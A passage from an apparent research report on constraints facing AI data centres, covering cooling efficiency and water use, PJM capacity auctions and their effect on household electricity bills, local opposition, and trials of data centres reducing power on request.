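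Projects can also fall behind after construction starts. Microsoft paused the second phase of Fairwater in January 2025, and Epoch AI expects it to take longer than planned. Fermi America, which raised $746 million by selling shares to the public, plans a 17 GW campus at Amarillo, Texas, equal to the total capacity the IEA's 93 sites had reached by September 2026. In April 2026 the company had no tenant, buildings or chief executive, Energy Central reported, and satellite tracking by the research firm Cleanview had found no meaningful progress since February.

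## Measurements of cooling: how much of a site's power reaches the chips

The more of a site's power goes to cooling, the fewer chips the site can run. With a limit of 100 MW, a site with a PUE (total power divided by computing power) of 1.1 can run 91 MW of computers, while one with a PUE of 1.4 can run only 71 MW. The more efficient site can therefore run 27% more chips. At 1.06 kW for each H100 and its share of the server, that is about 85,600 H100s instead of 67,200. At the $2.40 per chip-hour that Newkirk and colleagues use, the extra 18,300 chips would earn about $385 million a year.

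The owner gains this much only if power limits how many chips the site can run. If each company could get only 60,000 chips, both sites would run them all, and the better cooling would save at most about $13 million a year in electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour.

### From the chip to the outside air

In an air-cooled server, fans blow air over metal fins attached to the chip. In a liquid-cooled one, coolant runs through a cold plate, a metal block with fine channels that sits on the chip. Pumps carry the warm coolant to a heat exchanger, where its heat passes to a separate loop of water that carries it outdoors.

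Operators have three main ways to get rid of the heat. A dry cooler blows outside air over the pipes. A cooling tower lets water evaporate, which carries off more heat. A chiller is a large refrigerator that makes the water colder than the outside air would, and it uses far more electricity than the other two.

A dry cooler cannot bring water below the temperature of the surrounding air, but evaporation can, especially where the air is dry. Cooling a site without running its chillers is called free cooling, and a site gets more hours of it if it can use warmer coolant. Zhang, Masanet and Wang (2026), in *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling*, modelled liquid-cooled sites in 57 cities across 19 climate zones. If coolant could enter the racks at 33 °C, evaporation alone would be enough for at least 99.5% of the year in every zone. Dry coolers would achieve the same only if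 the coolant could enter at 49 °C.

Dense AI racks need liquid cooling because air carries little heat. To remove 200 kW from a rack with air that warms by 10 °C, fans would have to push about 17 cubic metres through it every second. The front of a rack measures roughly 1.3 square metres, so the air would move at about 45 km/h. Water warming by the same amount could remove that heat at a flow of less than 5 litres a second. Designers pack chips this tightly because short connections let them exchange data faster. The Vera Rubin rack, at 190 to 230 kW, has no fans at all, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO confirms Vera Rubin NVL72 is now in production*.

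For the *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026*, Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) asked operators about the power of the most common type of rack in their data centres, and the answers averaged about 11 kW. Only 24% of operators had any rack of 30 kW or more.

### What operators measure

Google's *Growing the internet while reducing energy consumption* lists the PUE for each of the company's large campuses every quarter. Microsoft publishes averages for world regions and for some states and countries. The Uptime Institute, a research and certification company, has collected figures from a wide range of operators since 2007. The last column of the table shows how much computing equipment a 100 MW connection would power at each PUE.

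| Sites | PUE over a year | Computing on 100 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Google, all large sites | 1.09 | 92 MW |
| Google, Lancaster, Ohio | 1.04 | 96 MW |
| Google, Storey County, Nevada | 1.15 | 87 MW |
| Google, two sites in Singapore | 1.12 and 1.14 | 88–89 MW |
| Microsoft, all sites it fully controls | 1.17 | 85 MW |
| Microsoft, Wyoming | 1.11 | 90 MW |
| Microsoft, Arizona | 1.18 | 85 MW |
| Microsoft, Singapore | 1.34 | 75 MW |
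| Microsoft, Illinois | 1.35 | 74 MW |
| Donnellan and colleagues' survey, average site | 1.52 | 66 MW |
| Zhang and colleagues' model, liquid cooling | 1.07–1.19 | 84–93 MW |

Climate explains only part of this. Microsoft's PUE is far higher in Illinois than in Arizona, although Illinois is much cooler. Google's overhead in Singapore is well under half of Microsoft's, although both operate in the same heat. Microsoft evaporates almost no water there, which may account for some of the difference. Microsoft expects its figures to improve as its sites fill up, because pumps and transformers waste a larger share of the power in a half-empty building.

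The survey average of 1.52 is a poor guide to AI sites because it gives a small, old server hall the same weight as a giant new campus. Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026) weights the same survey by size and gets 1.36. New AI campuses probably have a lower PUE than that, though few companies disclose as much about individual sites as Google does.

Some power would be lost before reaching the chips even at a perfect PUE of 1.0. Engineers measure computing power where it enters the server, so losses in the server's own power supplies and voltage regulators count as computing. Mughees and colleagues warn against confusing these losses with those upstream, which PUE already counts as overhead. Their ranges for losses inside the server imply that a site with a 100 MW connection delivers 75 to 80 MW to the chips and other circuit-board components at a PUE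 of 1.1, and 59 to 63 MW at a PUE of 1.4.

Power for the fans inside servers also counts as computing power, which can make PUE misleading. If air-cooled servers draw 100 kW, including 10 kW for their fans, and the rest of the building uses 20 kW, the PUE is 1.20. Removing the fans without changing anything else cuts the site's draw from 120 kW to 110 kW but raises its PUE to 1.22.

### The hottest hours

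An annual average understates the power that a site must reserve for cooling. Google's Nevada campus had a PUE of 1.09 in the first quarter of 2025 and 1.22 in the third. A 100 MW connection would supply 92 MW of computing at the winter figure, 82 MW at the summer one, and less than that on the hottest afternoons.

Newkirk and colleagues calculate PUE hour by hour from local weather, using a model that Nuoa Lei and Eric Masanet developed for different cooling systems and climates. They size the power supply for a PUE that the site exceeds in only 1% of hours. The owner either pays for that capacity all year or slows the chips down when it gets hot.

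A data centre's cooling load tends to peak when the grid has the least power to spare, because homes and offices also run their air conditioners on hot afternoons. Capacity also tends to cost the most at these times, as the next section explains. A site that generates its own power has a similar problem, because gas turbines produce less power in hot air.

### Water in place of electricity

Evaporating water lets an operator avoid much of this peak, but draws on the local water supply. *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026) describes the usual trade-off, in which evaporative systems use more water, while dry cooling can eliminate on-site water use but needs more electricity. Generating that electricity may also use water at a power plant elsewhere.

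Microsoft's Arizona sites keep their PUE down to 1.18 in a desert by using 1.63 litres of water per kilowatt-hour of computing, six times the company's global average of 0.27. At that rate, 100 MW of computers running all year would use about 1.4 billion litres. The largest sites use several times as much. Google's campus in Council Bluffs, Iowa, used 6.6 billion litres (1,746 million gallons) in a year, according to Cardinal News (2026).

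Comparisons between companies are unreliable. *Reviewing fleet average onsite water and infrastructure energy efficiency*, a white paper summarised on the researcher Jonathan Koomey's website, found that seven of the twenty largest operators publish no figure for water use per kilowatt-hour. Some of the others count all the water they take in, while some count only what evaporates. Amazon's cloud business paid for the white paper, which ranks Amazon lowest for water use.

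Operators can also save water by running their existing equipment differently. Microsoft (2026) reports that its Phoenix data centres cut water use per kilowatt-hour by 23% in a year, partly by comparing actual use with what the weather should have required. Zhang and colleagues found a much larger possible saving in their model. When cooling towers used water at any outdoor temperature above 1 °C, the median site evaporated 1.21 litres per kilowatt-hour. The median fell to 0.37 when they used it only above 20 °C, and to 0.03 when they used it only above 30 °C. Using water only in the hottest hours would keep most of the benefit to the grid, because those are the hours when the site most needs to cut its electricity use. But a town's demand for water also peaks on hot days, and its pipes and treatment plant must have enough capacity for the day of highest demand.

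The trade-off may weaken as coolant gets warmer. In Zhang and colleagues' model, dry cooling had a lower PUE than evaporative cooling in about three-quarters of the combinations of climate and coolant temperature, partly because they assumed that a cooling tower's spray pumps run continuously. Those combinations include coolant as hot as 50 °C, though. Evaporative cooling still had the lower PUE when the coolant was cool or the climate dry.

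### Coolant at 45 °C

In January 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that Vera Rubin racks could take in water at 45 °C and that "no water chillers are necessary for data centers". Fierce Network's *Supercomputers can stay chill with hot water says Nvidia* reports that he said the previous generation, Grace Blackwell, accepted water at the same temperature. Unlike Grace Blackwell, the new rack is entirely liquid-cooled, so it doesn't need cold air for the parts that fans used to cool.

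The model supports Huang's claim for 77% of the world's land, where dry coolers would be enough for at least 99.5% of hours with coolant at 45 °C. NVIDIA's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub* makes a slightly weaker claim than Huang's, allowing that some climates might need chillers for "maybe 1% of the year". The head of LiquidStack, which sells cooling equipment, told the trade publication Facilities Dive that chillers could still have a role.

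The hottest 1% of the year lasts 88 hours. An owner who wants full output in those hours must buy chillers and reserve power for them. Slowing the chips by 10% during those hours would lose only 0.1% of the year's computing, so leaving out the chillers would often make more sense. Zhang and colleagues put the PUE of a current liquid-cooled site without chillers at 1.07 to 1.08, if the site also has very efficient backup power equipment. Newkirk and colleagues' 131 MW design load implies a PUE of about 1.17 in nearly the worst hours. Lowering the PUE from 1.17 to 1.08 would let the same connection power about 8% more computing.

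Some of that gain may be lost because transistors leak more current as they get hotter, so a chip with warmer coolant draws more power for the same work. Using measurements from current GPUs, Zhang and colleagues calculated the coolant temperature at which an evaporatively cooled site uses the least total electricity. It was 21 °C in San Francisco and 31 °C in Hong Kong, well below 45 °C. PUE kept falling above those temperatures because the leaked power counts as computing. Nobody outside Nvidia seems to know how much more power a Rubin chip draws with 45 °C coolant.

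### When cooling fails

Denser racks leave less time to react to a fault. If a 200 kW rack had 100 litres of coolant in and around it and heat stopped leaving the loop, the coolant would warm by 1 °C about every two seconds. Operators therefore have to provide backup batteries for the pumps as well as the computers.

Cooling has failed at conventional data centres in both hot and cold weather. On 19 July 2022, when Britain recorded 40 °C for the first time, several redundant cooling systems failed together at a Google data centre in London. Google shut down some of the machines to protect them, and some customers lost service. In late November 2025, during cold weather, the cooling plant failed at a CyrusOne data centre in Aurora, near Chicago, which stopped futures trading on the CME exchange for about ten hours.

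Cooling failures are much less common than electrical ones. When the Uptime Institute asked 85 operators what caused their most recent serious outage, 56% blamed power equipment, and no other cause accounted for more than 13%. The sample is small and includes few AI sites. Donnellan and colleagues expect cooling risks to become more complex as racks get denser.

### Has cooling held up projects?

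A shortage of cooling equipment does not seem to be delaying large new campuses. The IEA's list of bottlenecks includes turbines, transformers and memory but not cooling equipment, and of the executives quoted earlier, only Elon Musk named cooling. It may have delayed his own Colossus 2, where Epoch AI at first found enough cooling for only about a third of the gigawatt he had claimed. But xAI may have been adding chips and cooling together in stages.

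Water has delayed at least one project. Song and colleagues report that in 2026 a utility near Detroit suspended a data centre's water supply for 12 months, and that Detroit's council opposed unrestricted water use by data centres. *Energy-Aware Computing in the Year 2026* (2026) says that towns short of water increasingly refuse permits for liquid-cooled sites. If so, some of these refusals are mistaken, because a sealed coolant loop with dry coolers evaporates no water.

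More often, concern about water changes the design. Google says it chooses air cooling or recycled water where the local source is at high risk. Its data centre in Horndal, Sweden, on which work began in June 2026, will use air cooling after residents objected to it using a nearby lake, according to PPC Land's *Google cuts operational emissions 2 as AI supply chain emissions rise 25*. Air cooling is an easy choice in Sweden's climate, but in Arizona it would use more of the site's power connection and leave less for the chips.

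Cooling is a separate limit in older buildings. A hall with 1,000 racks of 5 kW each has enough electricity for about 25 Vera Rubin racks, but its air-cooling system could not cool any of them. The owner would first have to install pipes, pumps and heat exchangers, probably while other customers' servers were still running. A company with a spare hall and a six-year wait for a new connection could still get more computing sooner by doing this work.

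## Electricity prices: capacity auctions and household bills

A grid needs enough power plants to meet demand on its hottest afternoons and coldest mornings, and some of those plants run for only a few days a year. Selling electricity on those days may not cover the cost of keeping a plant open, so PJM, which runs the grid in 13 states and Washington, D.C., also pays owners to promise that their plants will be available. It sets that payment in a capacity auction. In July 2026 PJM held the auction for the year starting in June 2028. The price was eleven times what it had been four auctions earlier, and PJM still could not buy as much capacity as it needed.

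### How the auction sets a price

PJM works out how much capacity would keep shortages down to about one in ten years, and calls this its reliability requirement. It then draws a demand curve, which gives the price it will pay for each amount of capacity. The price is high if capacity is scarce and falls towards zero if there is more than enough. Plant owners state how much capacity they can offer and the lowest price they would accept. PJM accepts the cheapest offers first and stops where the next one would cost more than the curve allows. Every accepted plant earns the same price, even if its owner would have taken less.

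Under this rule, a small rise in demand can cause a very large rise in cost. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a region needs 100 MW. Its operator will pay $400 per megawatt per day if it can get only 95 MW, and the price falls by $40 for each megawatt beyond that. Owners offer 80 MW at any price and another 25 MW for at least $50. The operator buys 103.75 MW at $50 each, for about $5,200 a day. Then a data centre adds 10 MW to the region's needs, so the operator will now pay $400 per megawatt if it can get only 105 MW, which is all the region's plants can supply. It pays $42,000 a day, eight times as much as before, for 1.25 MW more capacity, and is still 5 MW short of its new target.

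In this example, a price cap of $200 would lower the payment to $21,000 a day, and the operator would still get all 105 MW because no owner asked for more than $50. The cap would reduce the region's capacity only if some owners wanted more than $200, or if the lower price led someone to close a plant or decide against building one.

PJM introduced a cap and a floor on capacity auction prices after an agreement with Josh Shapiro, the governor of Pennsylvania. In announcing the July 2026 results, PJM (2026) said that these limits cover four auctions and protect consumers and investors from volatile prices. All three auctions held under the cap so far have cleared at the cap price.

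### Five auctions

The table draws on PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026). The reserve margin is the capacity PJM secured beyond forecast peak demand, as a share of that demand.

| Year starting in June | Price per MW per day | PJM's simulated price without a cap | Reserve margin (target) | Shortfall | Price × capacity bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $28.92 | No cap applied | 20.4% (17.7%) | None | $2.2 billion |
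| 2025 | $269.92 | No cap applied | 18.5% (17.8%) | None | $14.7 billion |
| 2026 | $329.17 (cap) | $388.57 | 18.9% (18.6%) | None | $16.1 billion |
| 2027 | $333.44 (cap) | $529.80 | 14.9% (20.0%) | 6.5 GW | $16.4 billion |
| 2028 | $325.00 (cap) | $554.72 | 14.7% (20.0%) | 6.8 GW | $16.4 billion |

A capped price is a poor measure of how scarce capacity is. The price fell by 2.5% in the latest auction, but the cap had also fallen. The simulated price, which PJM calculates from the same offers without a cap, rose by almost 5%. In northern Illinois it was $776.69.

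Without the price cap, the July auction would have cost $13.3 billion more and brought in only 77 MW more capacity, because nearly every plant on offer had already sold. The cap kept out more capacity in the previous auction, when owners of about 810 MW asked for higher prices than it allowed, according to PJM's inquiry into that auction's shortfall. Those plants would have filled only an eighth of the shortfall. PJM cautions that it does not know what owners would have offered without a cap.

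The cap may matter more for plants not yet built, and PJM acknowledges that the cap can reduce investment. But PJM held the July auction only 23 months before the delivery year, instead of the usual three years or more. Turbine makers have also sold most of their output until about 2030, so a price of $555 could hardly have led to a new gas plant by June 2028. The State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026) gives two other reasons why investors hold back: nobody knows how far data-centre demand will grow, and PJM may soon change the market rules.

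The shortfall means that PJM would have to run the grid with smaller reserves than its standard requires, which would raise the risk of running short of electricity. It does not mean that PJM expects blackouts in 2028.

### What 100 MW costs

PJM forecasts a peak of 165,954 MW for the year from June 2028, according to PJM's *2028/2029 RPM Base Residual Auction Planning Period Parameters* (2026), and requires 156,013 MW of capacity. That is 0.94 MW for every megawatt of peak demand. The ratio is below one, despite the reserve margin, because PJM counts each plant at less than its full output to allow for breakdowns. A data centre that draws 100 MW at peak hours therefore has to pay for about 94 MW:

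94 MW × $325 × 365 days ≈ $11.2 million a year

At the 2024 price, the same data centre would have paid about $1 million. The increase is large but hardly matters to an AI company. A data centre with a design load of 100 MW can power about 76,000 H100 chips, which would earn $1.6 billion a year at the rental price that Newkirk and colleagues use. The capacity charge equals two and a half days of that income, or a little over four days at the uncapped price.

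Other businesses notice higher capacity prices more. Peter Cavan of Unison Energy estimated that the monthly capacity charge for a 10 MW industrial customer would rise from around $6,000 in 2024 to roughly $70,000 in 2028, Utility Dive reports. Because data centres barely reduce their use when prices are high, other customers have to make most of the cuts in demand, or new power plants have to meet the extra demand.

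### How much of the increase comes from data centres

Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, estimated this by rerunning each auction without data-centre demand in the forecast. The cost figures in the table come from S&P Global (2026) and Utility Dive, and the demand figures come from Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026).

| Year starting in June | Data-centre demand in the forecast | Cost added by data centres | Share of the auction's total |
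|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 7.9 GW | $9.3 billion | 63% |
| 2026 | 12.0 GW | $7.3 billion | 45% |
| 2027 | 17.1 GW | $6.5 billion | 40% |
| 2028 | Not available | $6.3 billion | 38% |

The four amounts add up to $29.4 billion, or 46% of the total for these auctions. Data-centre demand more than doubled between the first auction and the third, but the cost attributed to it fell, largely because of the price cap. Without data centres, the latest auction would have cost about $10 billion, which implies a price of roughly $200. With them, the price could rise only to the $325 cap. If it had risen to PJM's simulated $555, data centres would have added about $20 billion instead of $6.3 billion.

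Of the $6.5 billion for 2027, about $6.2 billion relates to data centres that developers had not yet built, Utility Dive reports. If all 17.1 GW opened, data centres would pay about $1.9 billion in capacity charges, using the same calculation as for the 100 MW site. Other customers would pay about $4.6 billion more than they would have without the data centres. If the new sites never open, other customers will pay nearly all of the $6.5 billion.

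One weakness of the reruns is that they change demand but keep the power plants' offers as they were. Without data centres, prices would have stayed lower, so owners might have closed more plants and planned fewer new ones, and the price would have risen later anyway. According to RTO Insider, Monitoring Analytics accepts that supply would eventually have tightened, but argues that this would have happened slowly enough for the market to respond. Its president, Joseph Bowring, wants PJM to take new data centres out of the auction, so the estimates support his proposal. He gave the figure for 2028 to Utility Dive by email before his company had published its analysis.

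Data centres account for only part of the first jump in price. Without them, the auction for 2025 would have cost about $5.4 billion, or about $110 per megawatt per day, still nearly four times the price for 2024.

Another cause was a change in how PJM rates power plants. It had previously reduced each conventional plant's capacity according to how often the plant broke down. For 2025 it began to rate plants by their expected contribution when the grid is most at risk. Monitoring Analytics estimated that the new ratings added about $4.4 billion to the cost of that auction, Utility Dive reports. This estimate overlaps with the $9.3 billion for data centres. If it didn't, only $1 billion would be left for everything else, less than half the cost of the whole auction the year before. When supply is tight, removing either the extra demand or the stricter ratings lowers the price sharply, so both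 estimates include some of the same money.

Ratings also complicate comparisons between years. PJM's gas capacity rose by 5.6 GW in the latest auction, although new plants and upgrades of all kinds added only 0.5 GW. PJM attributes the rise mainly to higher ratings, coal units that switched to gas, and plants that had stayed out of the previous auction. PJM's capacity requirement rose by 3.6 GW, but only about 1.3 GW of that came from higher forecast demand. The rest came from an increase in the ratio of capacity to peak demand from 0.926 to 0.94. Over the same period, coal capacity fell by 2.9 GW, mostly because owners closed plants or converted them to gas.

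Analysts at SemiAnalysis mostly blame PJM. In *Full of Cold Air*, Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) reconstruct the model that PJM uses to decide how many plants it needs, and estimate that errors in it cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. SemiAnalysis sells its version of the model, and PJM's critics are among the likely buyers. But even Monitoring Analytics said that the prices for 2025 partly reflected PJM's decisions about how to define supply and demand. The two explanations are compatible. In the invented region, with 105 MW of plants and a target of 110 MW, a rule that cut the plants' ratings by another 2 MW would have cost little when the region had spare capacity but a great deal once it had none.

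### From the auction to the bill

Suppliers pass the costs of capacity, energy (the electricity itself) and transmission on to households. The total in the table's last column is 50% higher than in the first half of 2025. The 2026 figures come from Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Finds PJM Wholesale Electricity Markets Competitive* (2026).

| Wholesale cost per MWh in PJM | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
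|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | $32.59 | $49.28 | $72.68 |
| Capacity | $3.61 | $13.09 | $19.61 |
| Transmission | $17.73 | $18.53 | $19.88 |
| Other | $1.59 | $1.77 | $2.33 |
| Total | $55.52 | $82.67 | $114.50 |

Capacity costs have risen by the largest percentage, but energy costs have added more dollars. Monitoring Analytics calculates that data centres added $11.11 per megawatt-hour through the capacity market in the first half of 2026. For a household that uses 900 kWh a month, that is $10 a month if the supplier passes on the full amount. The estimate leaves out energy and transmission costs, which Bowring says data centres have also raised. More expensive fuel accounts for about a third of the year's increase in energy prices, and nearly half comes from a penalty that PJM adds to the price when a transmission line is overloaded. Data centres may have contributed to the overloading, but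 the published figures do not show how much.

The effect on bills varies by state, partly because utilities that own power plants or hold long contracts do not pay the auction price for all their capacity. In June 2025 New Jersey's regulator called capacity prices "the main driver" of monthly bill increases of $22.67 to $28.02, according to The Energy News Beat's *Who Pays for the Data Center's Power Plant?* The vice chair of Pennsylvania's utility commission testified that the state's average household bill rose from $106.03 a month in 2020 to $166.73 in 2025. Most of that rise came before the first expensive auction took effect in June 2025, so capacity prices cannot be its main cause. Maryland's consumer advocate expects customers of two utilities to see different changes in 2026–27, with Pepco's paying $2.50 a month more and BGE's paying $3.36 less after credits.

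PJM buys capacity years ahead, so bills will likely stay high until at least 2030 even if its reforms work, according to WVTF's *The Mid-Atlantic's electric grid operator is taking steps* (2026).

### When a large new user lowers bills

A new data centre can raise or lower its neighbours' electricity prices, depending on how much the utility has to spend to serve it. Suppose a utility spends $1 billion a year on lines and plants and sells 10 TWh, a fixed cost of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A data centre then buys another 1 TWh. If the utility can serve it with existing equipment, the fixed cost falls to 9.1 cents for everyone. If the utility has to spend another $150 million a year on lines and plants, and spreads the cost evenly, the fixed cost rises to 10.5 cents. It stays at 10 cents if the extra spending is $100 million a year.

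In 2025, Berkeley Lab researchers led by Ryan Wiser compared changes in electricity demand and retail prices across American states from 2019 to 2024 to find the net effect of demand growth on prices. Prices tended to rise less where demand grew more. In their statistical model, a 10% increase in a state's demand was associated with a price about 0.6 cents per kilowatt-hour lower. This fits the case in which utilities have spare equipment.

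The result covers all kinds of demand, not data centres alone, and low prices may be partly a cause of demand growth rather than an effect, since companies that use a lot of electricity choose states where it is cheap. The data also end before the first expensive capacity auction took effect. In states where utilities own their plants and regulators set rates to cover costs, a new customer can reduce other customers' share of the fixed costs, as in the example. In PJM's auction, by contrast, extra demand raises the price that every existing plant earns, even though those plants cost no more to run. Customers in PJM can therefore pay more even before anyone has built a new plant.

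Virginia has the world's largest concentration of data centres. In December 2024 its legislature's audit commission reported that they were paying their full share of costs under the rates then in force. Consultants for the commission also modelled the state's grid under different rates of growth. They found that a typical household served by Dominion Energy, the state's largest utility, could pay $14 to $37 more a month by 2040, excluding inflation, for power plants and transmission. Data centres that pay their full share now could therefore still raise household bills once the grid's spare capacity runs out.

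### Making data centres pay their own way

Separate tariffs for large users, such as AEP Ohio's, protect other customers from the cost of lines built for a half-empty site, but not from the capacity price, which PJM sets for the whole region. A household in Maryland therefore pays more when PJM adds a data centre in Ohio to its demand forecast. After the December 2025 auction, Maryland's People's Counsel, David Lapp, said that "[h]ardly any of these data centers are located in Maryland" (Phillips, *Maryland Ratepayers Are Paying for Data Centers Built Elsewhere*). Lapp's office has also complained to federal regulators that Marylanders will pay about $1.6 billion over ten years for transmission lines that serve data centres elsewhere.

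On 4 March 2026, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies pledged at the White House to protect consumers from price rises caused by their data centres. Bowring argues that they cannot keep this promise under PJM's current rules. Even if a company pays its own bill in full and contributes to new lines, its demand still raises the price everyone else pays.

He proposes removing the new demand from the auction. *Proposed reliability backstop auction design V6* (Monitoring Analytics, 2026) would require every data centre not running by June 2026 to sign a 15-year contract with a new power plant or buy capacity in a separate auction open only to new plants. The plant's output would have to match the data centre's use hour by hour, so a solar farm would qualify only with batteries. If either side failed to deliver, other customers would owe nothing. A data centre without new generation would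 have to accept cuts to its power supply.

AI companies could easily afford to pay for new capacity. PJM has proposed a maximum average price of $555 per megawatt per day in a one-time purchase of new capacity, at which 100 MW would cost about $19 million a year. Companies might find the wait for new plants harder to accept. *AI's Energy Challenge* (Prakash, 2026) quotes the energy analyst Jon Gordon, who observes that paying for power plants "doesn't get it online any faster". A data centre that had to wait for its own new plant would be waiting for the same turbines and transformers as everyone else. The rule would protect households by making the supply of that equipment the limit on new data centres.

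PJM has proposed a compromise in which it would buy about 6.8 GW from new sources that can start by June 2032, under contracts of up to 15 years. This would cost about $1.4 billion a year at the maximum price. PJM first planned to spread the cost over all customers in each area. In September 2026 FERC suspended the plan until the end of February 2027, saying this division "may be unjust and unreasonable". The Department of Energy told FERC that large users, not households, must pay for the generation they need. PJM's revised plan, filed on 29 October, divides the cost according to the growth in large users' demand.

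PJM plans to hold its next regular auction from 9 to 15 December, with forecast data centres still included. *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction* (Howland, 2026) reports that Monitoring Analytics and state consumer advocates asked it to wait. PJM's board refused, and on 27 November advocates from five states asked FERC to order a delay. The board's chair, Paula Conboy, argues that buying less capacity would harm reliability and that the cap will keep costs from rising above their present level, according to *Maryland Wants PJM's December Auction Delayed Over Data Center Costs* (Phillips). She is right about the cap, but the present level already includes the cost of data centres. Monitoring Analytics warns that including them again could add $5 billion to $10 billion. The low end is plausible. The cap is $125 per megawatt per day above the price of about $200 implied by Monitoring Analytics'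 last rerun, a difference of $6.3 billion a year.

### Opposition as a limit

People who are angry about their bills can stop a data centre that the grid could have served. They do so mostly through local government, because a developer usually needs a city or county to approve the land use. They also complain about noise, water and the loss of farmland.

Prakash writes that opposition from communities and officials blocked $18 billion of data-centre projects in the year to May 2026, but does not say who counted them. Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security firm 10a Labs, published the same figure for May 2024 to March 2025, so Prakash's may be out of date. Data Center Watch also counted another $46 billion of projects as delayed in that period. The research service Heatmap Pro searched press accounts, public records and project announcements, and counted at least 25 projects that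 developers cancelled in 2025 after local opposition, with a combined demand of at least 4.7 GW.

These counts measure lost computing only roughly. The dollar figures are the sums that developers announced, and a developer who loses one site may build at another. Some of the cancelled projects might have failed anyway for lack of money, tenants or power. But the counts also can't include projects that developers never proposed because they expected opposition. The 4.7 GW is less than 0.5% of the 1,066 GW of American connection requests, most of which will come to nothing, but more than half of the roughly 7.5 GW a year that the IEA's 93 AI sites added worldwide.

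Governments have also imposed general moratoria on data-centre projects. St. Charles, Missouri, banned new data centres for a year in August 2025, after residents objected to a proposed site near the city's wells. In 2026 Texas's governor ordered a statewide pause. In July 2026 the credit-rating agency Morningstar DBRS warned that states were considering new taxes, restrictions and moratoria, and that opposition could make loans to data-centre projects riskier. Lenders would then charge more, which would hurt smaller developers first.

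A moratorium can delay a data centre even where power is plentiful, and paying extra for turbines will not shorten it. Companies could probably do more to prevent moratoriums, for example by covering the costs their data centres add to other customers' bills. Other customers would pay $4.6 billion a year for 17.1 GW of data centres, or about $270 million per gigawatt. That is about 3% of the annual cost of a gigawatt of data centres, which Epoch AI estimates at $8.5 billion, and less than the rental income lost if the chips are delayed by a week.

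## Trials of data centres that reduce their load on request

PJM's capacity auction pays for power plants that the grid needs on only a few days a year. A data centre that drew less power on those days would need fewer such plants, and a utility might be able to connect it before building new ones. Engineers have tested such reductions on working AI chips, and several companies have signed agreements to make them on a far larger scale.

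### Room outside the peak hours

A grid needs enough equipment to meet its highest hour of demand, and much of that equipment is little used at other times. *From Barrier to Bridge* (Bashir, Sherwood and colleagues, 2026) puts PJM's peak at 160.6 GW and its average at 94.5 GW. Texas peaks at 85.5 GW and averages 54.4 GW, while New York peaks at 31.9 GW and averages 17.3 GW. Not all of the difference is spare capacity, because plants close for repairs and solar farms produce nothing at night.

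Suppose, with invented numbers, that a region's demand peaks at 100 GW and it wants to add 10 GW of data centres without raising that peak. The data centres can run at full power whenever other customers use less than 90 GW. If other customers exceed 90 GW in 60 hours a year, and use 94 GW on average in those hours, the data centres must cut their draw by an average of 4 GW. Over the year they lose 240 GWh of a possible 87,600 GWh, or 0.27%.

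In 2025 researchers at Duke University did this kind of calculation using past demand across most of the United States. They estimated that the grid has room for 76 GW of new demand if the new users give up 0.25% of their electricity, the figure cited earlier. Duke's Nicholas Institute also estimated that flexible data centres could save $40 billion to $150 billion of capital investment over a decade, according to CNA's *Data centers' 'flexible' power usage could save the grid billions*.

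The percentage is small, but some of the cuts must be deep. In the invented region, the data centres would have to stop drawing grid power entirely in the highest hour. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues, 2025) cites a larger estimate of up to 100 GW, for users who cut their draw by about 25% for up to 200 hours a year. The paper calls this far less than 1% of the time, but 200 hours is 2.3% of a year. The users would lose only about 0.6% of their annual electricity. With a 25% cut, 100 GW of data centres would still draw 75 GW, so the grid would need that much to spare even in its worst hours.

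Estimates based on past peaks assume that the grid can still serve those peaks comfortably, which may no longer be true. PJM's last auction fell 6.8 GW short of its target. According to the blogger kilovar1959 (2026), in *The Record We Won’t Know for Sixty Days*, PJM obtained federal authority to call on standby generators during a heat wave in the summer of 2026, for the third time that year. PJM got through without cutting off ordinary customers, but the blogger doubts that it could have done so with another 20 GW of demand.

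### How a data centre cuts its draw

Slowing the chips is the fastest way to reduce load. A chip's power depends on its clock speed and on the square of its voltage, and a slower chip can run at a lower voltage. If voltage fell in step with speed, running 10% slower would cut power by 27% (0.9³ = 0.73). Real chips save less, because some of their power does not depend on speed. Colangelo and colleagues found that Nvidia's A100 lost little performance when its power limit was set just below the usual 400 watts, and much more at lower limits. Training a model from scratch lost more performance than fine-tuning an existing model or inference.

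Operators can also pause jobs or give them fewer chips. Before pausing a training job, the software saves a checkpoint, a copy of the job's progress from which it can restart. Pausing jobs saves more power than slowing them, but pausing every job in a training facility would cut its power by 75–80%, because the facility still draws the rest when idle. To cut more, the operator has to switch servers off.

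A company with several sites can send work to a region whose grid has power to spare. It can also run the chips on batteries or generators, which reduces its draw from the grid without reducing computing. But batteries run down, and generators need fuel and usually an air permit.

### The Phoenix trial

Emerald AI, which sells software for managing data-centre power, ran a field trial in Phoenix, Arizona, in May 2025 with Oracle, Nvidia, local utilities and the research institute EPRI. The trial used 256 A100 chips in a commercial Oracle data centre. The utilities asked for a 25% cut from the cluster's average power for three hours, with 15 minutes to ramp down and 15 to ramp back up. The cluster also had to stay at or below its earlier power level afterwards, because a surge of postponed work could create a new peak.

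Emerald AI's software chose which jobs to slow or pause based on each job's class. The four classes set how far a job's average output could fall over three to six hours.

| Class | Slowdown allowed | Jobs in the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Flex 0 | None | Inference that cannot wait |
| Flex 1 | Up to 10% | Some inference |
| Flex 2 | Up to 25% | Fine-tuning, some inference |
| Flex 3 | Up to 50% | Training, some fine-tuning and inference |

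The cluster met the target on 1 and 3 May, the two days of the trial that coincided with a utility's peak. It also made the cuts required in a replay of a Californian power emergency from August 2020, reducing its load by 15% and then another 10%. Colangelo and colleagues report that across 33 experiments with 212 jobs in all, no job slowed by more than its class allowed.

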